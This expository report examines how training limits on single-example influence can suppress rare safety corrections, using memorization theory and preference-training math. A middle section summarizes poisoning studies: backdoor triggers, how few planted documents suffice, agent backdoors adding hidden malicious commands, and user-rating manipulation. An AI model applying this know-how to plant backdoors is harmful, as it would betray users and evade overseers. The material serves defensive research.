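# Limiting the influence of single training examples and learning from rare safety corrections

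## What it means to limit the influence of one training example

Limiting the influence of single training examples means training a machine-learning model so that adding or removing any one example changes its behaviour only a little. Developers have good reason to do this, because one example among many thousands may be wrong, malicious or private. But a single example can also be both correct and important. Suppose an expert notices that a model gives dangerous help with a certain kind of request, and records the problem once. That record is a correction, which is a training example, label or flag used to stop or change a specific harmful behaviour. If nothing else in the data covers the problem, a training method that caps the effect of every example also limits what the model learns from the correction. How much the model still learns from it depends on the method.

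### Learning by gradient steps

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training changes the parameters in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a loss for each one, a number that is high when the model does badly on that example. It also computes each example's gradient: the direction and size of the parameter change that the example calls for. Then it averages the gradients and moves the parameters:

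new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here B is the number of examples in the batch, g₁ to g_B are their gradients, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The minus sign is there because gradients point towards higher loss.

Dividing by B already dilutes each example. In a batch of 250, each example's gradient has a weight of 1/250 in the average, and an example contributes nothing to steps whose batches leave it out. But gradients differ in size, so examples with equal weight can have unequal influence. An example the model already handles well has a gradient close to zero, while a surprising one can have a large gradient and affect the average much more.

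### Fine-tuning on human comparisons

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and much of it uses human comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The recipe starts with about 10,000 example answers for the model to imitate, then uses comparisons on about 100,000 prompts (InstructGPT used 33,000), and ends with reinforcement learning.

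The comparisons train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the person's choice. In the reinforcement learning stage, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

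A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment. If training chases its scores too hard, the main model can end up repeating itself, switching languages or producing nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and penalize the new model for departing from it:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

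The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are the same. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, takes gradient steps directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. Lambert shows that each comparison's gradient is weighted by σ(score of the rejected answer − score of the chosen one), which lies between 0 and 1. The two models are identical before the first step, so every comparison starts with a weight of 0.5, but the weights later spread out. A comparison that the model gets right by three points has a weight of about 0.05, while one that it gets wrong by two points has a weight of 0.88, more than 18 times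 as much. Without intervention, DPO therefore gives more weight to comparisons the model has not yet learned, which helps a rare correction.

Training datasets have grown since InstructGPT. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million comparisons, and AI models now make many of the judgments that people used to make. As a result, each human comparison is a smaller share of the data.

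### Measuring the influence of one example

Per-example influence is how much the trained model's behaviour changes when one training example is added or removed. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write it as a difference between two probabilities. For a training example i and any test case z:

influence of i on z = Pr(model is right on z, trained with i) − Pr(model is right on z, trained without i)

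When the test case is the training example itself, the result is the memorization score, which Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, had introduced a year earlier:

- Right in 80% of training runs with the example and 10% without it: 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.
- Right in 95% of runs with it and 93% without it: 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02.

The model depended on the first example, but the second taught it almost nothing that the rest of the data had not already taught it. The memorization score measures only this dependence, and Feldman argues that accurate models need a good deal of it. He counts a label as memorized when the score passes some fixed level such as 0.5. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) restates his definition unchanged. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021)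 applied the idea to text by measuring how a model's predictions change when training omits one document. Most earlier measures had mainly picked up phrases that occur many times in the data.

Feldman calls a training method γ-memorization limited if no example, in any dataset, can have a memorization score above γ. With γ = 0.5, a model that would give an answer 1% of the time without the example can give it at most 51% of the time with the example. He notes that regularization, model compression and differential privacy all impose such limits. This report uses the broader term "influence limit" for any part of training that caps the influence of a single example, even if no one has calculated γ.

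The probabilities in these formulas are taken over training runs, because random starting settings or shuffled batches can produce different models from the same data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that influence should therefore describe the whole spread of outcomes. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions far less certain. This matters for safety because an average refusal rate of 90% could come from ten models that each refuse nine times in ten, or from nine that always refuse and one that never does. In the second case, a developer who trains only once could get the model that never refuses.

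To measure influence directly, one has to retrain the model. Measuring one example's score to within about 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred training runs without that example, and Feldman and Zhang estimated that scoring every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of runs. They instead trained several thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models that included a given example with those that didn't. Even for a model as small as GPT2-small, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples, with 50 random seeds.

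For larger models, researchers mostly estimate an example's influence instead of retraining. The common tool, the influence function, uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to predict the effect of slightly changing one example's weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a reward model and looked for comparisons that pulled the model away from a small set of carefully chosen ones. Of 100 real comparisons that the method flagged, human reviewers judged 47 to be mislabeled. The method is useful for finding errors, but the search targeted suspect labels, so 47% is not the error rate of unusual comparisons in general. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies found that influence estimates for language models can match the real effect of changing the data only weakly. Unless someone has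 retrained the model, the accuracy of an estimate of one correction's influence is therefore uncertain.

### A running example

The same invented example illustrates each influence limit. A developer fine-tunes a model on 100,000 preference comparisons, making three passes through the data in batches of 250. Each pass takes 400 steps, so the whole run takes 1,200.

One of the 100,000 comparisons comes from an expert who has found that the model gives dangerous help with one family of requests. The prompt is a request from that family, and the expert marks an answer that refuses as better than one that helps. No other comparison covers this family, so this one is a singleton, the only training example of its kind. The model now refuses such requests 1% of the time. That rate would stay the same if training left out the comparison, and the aim is to raise it to 90%.

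| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Comparisons in the dataset | 100,000 |
| Batch size | 250 |
| Steps in three passes | 1,200 |
| Steps that include the correction | 3 |
| Correction's share of the batch average in those steps | 1/250, or 0.4% |
| Refusal rate for the family, now and intended | 1% and 90% |
| Influence needed | 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 |

The correction is therefore used in three steps, each time as one of 250 comparisons. It is absent from the other 1,197 steps, and some of the comparisons in those steps favour fuller and more helpful answers, which may push the refusal rate back down. The 90% target is meant for comparing methods, and ordinary training might not reach it from a single comparison even with no deliberate limit in place.

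The sizes are realistic, if a little dated. The number of comparisons matches the classic recipe, and Lambert gives a batch size of 256 for fine-tuning the OLMo 2 models. Developers usually train a reward model for only one pass, to avoid overfitting, so three passes show the model the correction more often than usual. With one pass, the expert's comparison would appear in one step out of 400.

### Three ways a correction can fail

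A correction may never enter the data, and no change to the training method can recover a judgment that nobody recorded. The expert's report may stay in an email, or no expert may ever read the dangerous answer. Ordinary raters can make the problem worse if they prefer longer answers regardless of quality, a habit Min and colleagues study. A rater with this habit could mark detailed dangerous help as better than a short refusal.

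A correction can also enter the data, but an influence limit keeps it from changing the model enough. The dataset contains the correctly labeled comparison, yet the trained model still helps with the request that the expert flagged. The correction's memorization score is close to zero. This failure is the main subject here, and it is easy to miss because a developer who checks the dataset will find the correction there.

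In the remaining case, the model learns the correction only for its exact wording. The memorization score is high because the model now refuses the flagged request, but the influence on the rest of the family is low, so a user who rephrases the request still gets the dangerous help. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) showing that models do learn this narrowly. A model was trained to navigate city streets using directions such as "north" and "east", then tested with "left" and "right". Before training, it took 80.8% of steps correctly with the new directions. After fine-tuning on fixed demonstrations, it took only 1.3% correctly. When it was trained with reinforcement learning instead, it took 91.8% correctly.

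Safety training shows the same weakness. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training Anthropic's models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI, added midway through training, changed behaviour in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to fade after later training for reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Both studies used whole collections of training material, and a single comparison gives a model less to generalize from, so a developer should not assume that one comparison will cover a whole family of cases.

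If the model still helps with the flagged request, the correction was either missing from the dataset or too weak, and searching the dataset will show which. If the model refuses the flagged request but helps with rephrased versions, it has learned the correction too narrowly. Giving the comparison more weight may fix a correction weakened by a limit on its influence, but may not broaden one that the model learned too narrowly.

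### The limits

Some methods are designed to limit the influence of one example or one person. Differentially private training shrinks large gradients and adds random noise, so that the finished model reveals little about whether any one record was in the data. Robust aggregation replaces the average of many inputs with a rule, such as the median, that a few extreme inputs cannot move far. Combining raters means collecting several judgments of the same item and training on the majority or the average. This keeps one careless rater from deciding the label, but it also means that the other raters can outvote the only expert.

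Other methods limit influence as a side effect. Gradient clipping scales down any gradient above a set size, usually to stop a single bad step from disrupting training. Regularization favours simpler models, or models close to a reference model, which makes an unusual example harder to fit. Clipping in reinforcement learning removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. This keeps training stable, but it also slows the increase in a rare answer's probability, such as that of a refusal the model now gives 1% of the time.

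## Why developers limit the influence of single examples

A developer who assembles 100,000 comparisons cannot check each one carefully, and often doesn't know the people who supplied them. The data may include malicious, mistaken or private examples, as well as some with gradients large enough to destabilize training. Each of these problems needs a different kind of limit.

### What each danger requires of a limit

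Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces back to image classifiers. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker planned. Because attackers can choose their examples to suit the training method, a limit against poisoning has to hold for the worst examples anyone could write. It also has to hold for groups of examples, since an attacker can submit fifty that are each under the limit.

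Screening the data is a poor substitute for limiting the influence of single examples. In some attacks, a human reviewer would agree with the label on every planted example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several automatic filters on a mixture of 100 planted and 5,040 ordinary examples, and most configurations found none of the planted ones.

Honest labeling errors are easier to handle than deliberate ones. Raters get tired, misread answers or don't know the subject, but they don't choose their mistakes to do harm, so the mistakes partly cancel out. A limit on influence only has to stop one mistake from outweighing the correct labels around it, and a common kind of request may have hundreds of those. If an example is the only one of its kind, no correct labels can offset a mistake in it, so the developer must either limit its influence or have someone check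 it. Errors that many raters share, such as a preference for long answers, don't cancel out, and limiting the influence of single examples does little to reduce them.

Developers need to limit the influence of private data even when it is accurate. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted synthetic biographies into the training text of 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. When the text repeated a biography 16 times, someone who knew most of the person's details could get a missing detail from an 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100% accuracy. A privacy limit has to cover every record, including true and useful ones. Differential privacy states this requirement formally, with no exception for important corrections.

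Preventing unstable training requires the weakest limit, a cap on the size of each training step. This cap offers little protection against a patient attacker, because an example can still push the model in the same direction over many steps. A privacy guarantee is far stricter than a developer needs to cope with a few careless raters.

### How few planted examples are enough

The strongest case for limits comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce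 gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and at none with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier work had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would mean planting 260 million tokens.

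The number of examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with little effect on the result. They summarized the runs with a fitted formula, where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of planted examples:

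success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

In a calculation made for this reference, the formula gives a 50% success rate with about 17 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so an attack on a dataset 100 times larger needs only about three more examples. For a single planted example among 100,000, the formula gives a success rate below 0.01%. These figures are rough because, as Souly and colleagues warn, very different formulas could fit the same results.

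Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after all the planted ones reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

When each batch contained more planted examples, the model had to see more of them in total before they took effect. Souly and colleagues conjecture that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on such examples, but they leave testing this to future work. If they are right, the expert's comparison in the running example has little influence mainly because it appears in only three steps, and spreading copies across batches would help more than putting many in one batch. The size of the steps also matters. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, exceeding 80% success took 20 planted examples at the highest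 learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.

### What one user's ratings can do

Companies also train models on the ratings that ordinary users give to answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user who can only write prompts and rate the replies can change what a model presents as fact to all its users. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples, or about 200 ratings rather than one.

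After training, a model with 7 billion parameters chose a false claim about a fictional entity in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. That rate was still 73% when the data contained 100 of the attacker's ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, so the number of the attacker's ratings again mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other things and don't counteract them.

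The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 2,000 examples, the model went back to its original knowledge on fictional entities and financial news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were part of the attack, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to replace what it knows. By that reasoning, refusals should be fairly easy to teach, since the model already refuses other requests. But most of these results come from a training method that uses single ratings. With DPO, the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers.

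### Could a few good corrections work as well?

Gradient steps work the same way for good and bad examples. If 250 documents or 200 ratings can change a model, a similar number of good corrections might too. Souly and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the language-switching backdoor on examples of the right behaviour. With 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%.

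Most corrections may be harder to learn than this. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the data, so few other examples compete with it. But the expert's correction concerns requests that can look much like ordinary ones, for which the rest of the data favours a helpful answer. The model also has to recognize the whole family of requests without a fixed phrase to identify them.

More complicated behaviour seems to need more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands) to add a hidden malicious command once the date reached a certain year. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 and became common only from about 1,000. Chance mattered a lot near this threshold.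 Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so a developer could not tell from the loss whether a correction had worked.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that ordinary examples helped limit the behaviour to requests containing the trigger. When planted examples did not outnumber ordinary ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When planted examples outnumbered ordinary ones, only 7 of 27 did. A large set of corrections with too few contrasting examples could similarly teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

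In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a broader trigger, which was any file path containing a particular company's name. It worked about as well on paths that never appeared in the planted documents (92.0%) as on paths that did (92.2%). The model had generalized to new paths, though they all shared the company's name. This took roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of a training text of 100 billion tokens, far more than the gibberish backdoor needed. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, 2,500 documents produced the malicious command on just 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

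For the file-path trigger, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose led to 92.7% success after all later training, while documents that showed example conversations led to 3.2%. The expert's comparison is closer to an example conversation than to a stated rule, so the model might learn more from a written explanation of the danger. Hu and colleagues did not test this with safety corrections.

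Later training does not always remove what a model has learned. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor largely survived clean fine-tuning and was stronger in larger models. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) found that DPO on 10,000 mathematical comparisons weakened a planted behaviour but left its success rate above 50%. Because developers cannot rely on later training to undo the damage, they have more reason to limit the influence of single examples. The results also suggest that a correction can last once a model has properly learned it.

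The share of training data that examples make up can still matter when a model is learning a piece of text or knowledge. Wei and colleagues inserted the same passages the same number of times into training texts of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger text memorized them less well. By the end of training, the models had forgotten passages that appeared only in the first quarter. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also reports thresholds in the share of training data needed to acquire knowledge. There is good evidence that count matters more than share for backdoors, but developers should not assume the same for every kind of correction.

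Wei and colleagues also provide the closest test of a single example's influence. Including each test question just once in the training data raised accuracy on those questions in three benchmarks, but accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks improved little or not at all. On one benchmark, WinoGrande, models did worse on slightly altered versions of questions they had trained on than on entirely new questions. A model could learn the expert's comparison just as narrowly.

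The choice of examples also matters. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of planted examples fixed and changed only the selection, and attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Some examples repeat what others teach, while some have a larger combined effect than their separate effects would suggest. A developer who tests a limit only against attacks that use randomly chosen examples may therefore overestimate its safety. Similarly, ten well-chosen corrections might have more effect than ten near-copies.

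### Defences for preference data

Even when each person's contribution is limited, whoever assigns items to raters can still skew the trained model. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, studied an organizer who uses past judgments to predict which raters will call an answer unsafe, then assigns items accordingly. Every rater answers honestly and does a fixed amount of work. In one experiment, in which 104 people judged three chatbot conversations each, this raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 16% to 72%. In three other set-ups, the estimated increase was only 5 to 9 percentage points, and in one of them it could have been due to chance.

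Other work deals with false comparisons directly. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a large number of them, and studies attackers who reverse existing labels instead. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that does not need to know which labels are false. They use a simplified model in which a list of numbers, its features, describes each answer. Let v be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and z the chosen answer's lead in score. The comparison's DPO gradient, before and after someone reverses the label, is then:

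- Original label: −β × (1 − σ(z)) × v
- Reversed label: β × σ(z) × v
- Difference: β × v

The difference does not depend on the model's current parameters, so a developer can calculate its size for every comparison before training. The defence removes the K comparisons with the largest differences, where K is the maximum number of labels the attacker could have reversed. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct and no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, removal changes the average gradient by at most 4βK/N, where N is the number of comparisons. With K = 100, N = 100,000 and β = 0.1, the change is at most 0.0004.

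The average does not show what happens to a single comparison. The two responses differ by the same amount whether the label is true or false, so the defence treats an expert's correction the same way as an attack. In the running example, a refusal and detailed dangerous help differ so much that the comparison could easily be among the 100 that the defence removes. The correction would then have no influence.

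## What a model loses when it does not learn from rare examples

If an influence limit keeps the expert's comparison from changing the model, the developer loses any improvement the comparison would have produced. Feldman's theory of memorization offers a way to calculate this loss for ordinary accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. The calculation has to change for a safety correction, because some mistakes are much worse than others and because the expert searches for dangerous behaviour deliberately instead of sampling at random.

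### Feldman's model

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many kinds of case. Photographs of birds, for example, differ by species, angle and setting, and each combination could be its own kind. All cases of one kind have the same correct label. Each kind gets its frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies. The learner may start with this list, but not with the frequency of any particular kind.

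The training data are n random cases from the mixture, and the model is later given new cases from the same mixture. When there are many rare kinds, a good number appear exactly once in the data. The theory matters most when the model can't work out the label of one of these singletons from the other examples. The running example meets this condition, since the model refuses only 1% of the time without the correction.

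Feldman proves that, for any training method:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the trained model gets wrong

The lowest achievable error belongs to the best possible learner, which still makes mistakes on kinds that are missing from the data. The quantity τ₁ (tau-one) is the cost of each singleton the model fails to learn:

τ₁ = E[α² × (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α × (1 − α)^(n−1)]

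α is the frequency of a kind, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among n cases with probability n × α × (1 − α)^(n−1). The formula weights each possible frequency by that probability and takes the average, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. A model that gets the singleton wrong gets its whole kind wrong, and τ₁ is how often that kind is likely to come up again. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

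### Useful rare cases and worthless outliers

Some singletons belong to kinds that will come up again, and others are outliers that practically never will. Feldman's central point is that a learner cannot tell which is which from one sample.

He describes an extreme case with only two frequencies. Half of the data comes from n/2 kinds, each with frequency 1/n, and the other half comes from n²/2 kinds, each with frequency 1/n². With n = 100,000, the first group has 50,000 kinds that each appear about once in 100,000 cases, and the second has 5 billion kinds that each appear about once in 10 billion. We calculated for this reference that a dataset of 100,000 would contain about 18,400 singletons from the first group and 50,000 from the second. Only those from the first group, 27% of the total, are worth learning, and τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

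A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore the 50,000 outliers and lose almost nothing. Without that knowledge, it has to learn all 68,400 singletons to be sure of getting the 18,400 useful ones. Memorizing an outlier barely helps, but in this model it does no harm either, so the best policy is to memorize everything.

The argument requires enough kinds with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also shows that if every kind is either far more common than 1/n or rarer than 1/(2n²), a learner could get every singleton wrong and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. For n = 100,000, 1/(2n²) is one case in 20 billion, and the loss is at most 0.001 percentage points.

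### How much accuracy is at stake

Real data often falls between these extremes. A common model is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples:

- Each singleton the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error.
- About 17% of the samples, or 8,500, are singletons.
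- With ten equally common labels, a model that only guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong.
- The excess error is therefore 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7%.

The best achievable error in this case is about 15%, so the model's error is about 22%. With only two labels, guessing is right half the time, and the excess error falls to 4 percentage points above a best achievable 8.5%. Any method that keeps a model from fitting singletons, including differentially private training and strong regularization, causes a similar increase in error.

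Failing to learn one singleton adds very little to a model's error. If the figure of 0.47/n also held for the 100,000 comparisons in the running example, failing to learn the expert's correction would add 0.0000047, or about five wrong answers per million requests. A developer who tracks only average accuracy would not notice the difference.

### Wrong labels and narrow learning

The basic theorem assumes that every label is correct. In Feldman's extension to noisy labels, the cost of missing a singleton is τ₁ multiplied by a confidence margin:

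margin = Pr(recorded label is right) − Pr(the likeliest other label is right), or 0 if this is negative

If there are two possible answers and the recorded one has an 80% chance of being right, the margin is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Failing to learn the singleton then adds 60% as much expected error as it would if the label were certain. The best learner therefore still memorizes singletons, including some with wrong labels. Memorizing a wrong label can do harm when the example belongs to a common kind, where other examples already show the right label.

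Real examples rarely repeat word for word, so fitting one is useful only if the model treats other examples of the same kind in the same way. Feldman extends the theorem to account for this with a number λ₁ between 0 and 1, which he calls coupling. At 1, the model's predictions on the singleton and on the rest of its kind follow the same distribution. With coupling included, a missed singleton adds λ₁ × τ₁ to the model's expected error. Feldman proves that coupling is strong for certain linear classifiers when the kinds are distinct enough, and argues that neural networks probably behave similarly. A model that learns the expert's correction only for its exact wording has a λ₁ close to zero for that family, so the theorem gives almost no reason to want the correction learned.

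### When some mistakes are much worse than others

Five wrong answers in a million would be a weak reason to loosen any influence limit, so the case for learning a safety correction has to depend on how bad those answers are.

Feldman's proof makes this easy to include. It writes the expected error as a sum over kinds, and each term is the expected frequency of a kind times the chance that the model gets it wrong. Multiplying each term by the cost of a mistake on that kind turns expected error into expected harm. The resulting bound, derived for this reference, is:

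expected harm ≥ lowest achievable harm + τ₁ × sum over singletons of (cost of a mistake × margin × chance that the model gets it wrong)

The bound assumes that severe kinds are no rarer than other singletons. If they are rarer, they need their own, smaller τ₁. The table applies the bound to the running example with the Zipf figures. It assumes that the labels are certainly right and that the model always gets an unlearned kind wrong. An ordinary mistake has a weight of 1, and dangerous help has an arbitrary weight of 10,000.

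| What the model fails to learn | Frequency of each kind | Cost of a mistake | Expected harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary singleton | 4.7 in a million | 1 | 0.0000047 |
| All 17,000 ordinary singletons | 4.7 in a million | 1 | 0.08 |
| One safety correction | 4.7 in a million | 10,000 | 0.047 |
| A correction for a family 100 times rarer | 0.047 in a million | 10,000 | 0.00047 |

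With these numbers, missing one correction does more than half as much harm as missing every ordinary singleton in the dataset. Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 90% would reduce the harm by 0.89 × 0.047, or about 0.042. Even if the family were 100 times rarer, learning the correction would prevent as much harm as learning 100 ordinary singletons.

Considering severity also avoids part of the outlier problem, because an expert can often tell from the content of a single example how much damage an answer could do, even though nobody can tell from it how common that kind of example is.

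There is a serious objection to weighting by severity, which is that it also magnifies false alarms. Let p be the chance that refusing is right. Teaching the model to refuse then lowers expected harm when:

p × cost of dangerous help > (1 − p) × cost of a needless refusal

If the harms are 10,000 and 1, this holds for any p above about 0.01%, so the developer should apparently act even on a flag that is almost certainly wrong. Acting on one such flag does little damage, but anyone who can submit flags could label thousands of harmless requests as catastrophic and make the model useless for those requests. High-severity corrections are worth having someone check, since severity is only a weak reason to believe them.

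### What an expert's flag says about frequency

Feldman's formula for τ₁ relies on random sampling. A kind of example that appears once in 100,000 random cases probably has a frequency of around one in 100,000. The expert's comparison was not randomly sampled. Someone who spends a week trying to get dangerous answers from a model may find a request that real users would send once in a billion conversations, so the true frequency could be much lower than τ₁ suggests. It could also be higher, because people share prompts that work.

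The flag is better evidence of whether the label is right. An ordinary rater who picks the better of two answers 80% of the time gives a margin of 0.60, and an expert who is right 98% of the time gives a margin of 0.96, which makes the correction 1.6 times as valuable. Uncertainty about how often similar cases occur can easily change its value by a factor of 100 or more, so a developer would learn more from searching logs of real requests for such cases than from asking a second expert to confirm the label.

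### Evidence from image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory in 2020 on three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs).

About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. The memorized examples were therefore more useful than average, even though the highest-scoring ones included many ambiguous and mislabeled images. Most randomly chosen examples are easy, and removing them has little effect on accuracy.

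The theory also predicts that some test images depend on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the model had memorized the training image (a score of at least 0.25) and that image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on just one training image. In ImageNet, 1,298 test images depended on just one training image.

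They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in those pairs:

| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy without the influential ones |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Almost the entire loss fell on the 888 images. An average over the whole test set would show a drop of 2.5 points and hide the 27-point drop on those images. It would hide a missed safety correction in the same way.

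Some of these influences come from how people assembled the datasets. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller, and those pairs mostly showed similar scenes from unrelated sources. MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, had only 35 influential pairs.

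Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that takes less computation. They trained a network once on the full dataset, then repeatedly retrained only its last layer on random subsets. With this method, they found 38 training examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorization had happened in the earlier layers, so retraining only the last layer without a correction would be a poor test of what the model learned from it.

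### How language models learn rare facts

A language model can learn a fact gradually, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Most of the evidence on rare examples in language models concerns facts, which are easier to count and test than refusals.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

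To check for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with only a few, because the first model had barely learned those facts. The models of 2022 were already losing much of what the theory says a good learner should keep, even though no one had deliberately limited the influence of single examples. However, the document counts overstate how often the model saw each fact, since only a third of 300 documents checked contained enough information to answer the question.

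In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented people and places. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 steps. The researchers tracked the model's learning step by step. Each exposure immediately raised the probability the model assigned to the fact, and the first exposure raised it most. The gain then faded as the model trained on other text, quickly at first and more slowly later.

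A model retains a fact if it sees the fact again before the gain from the last exposure has faded. Chang and colleagues infer that the gap between exposures has an upper limit, and that a model never learns facts that appear less often than this, however long it trains. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated limit dozens of times shorter. They also found that models forgot passages repeated word for word somewhat faster than paraphrased ones.

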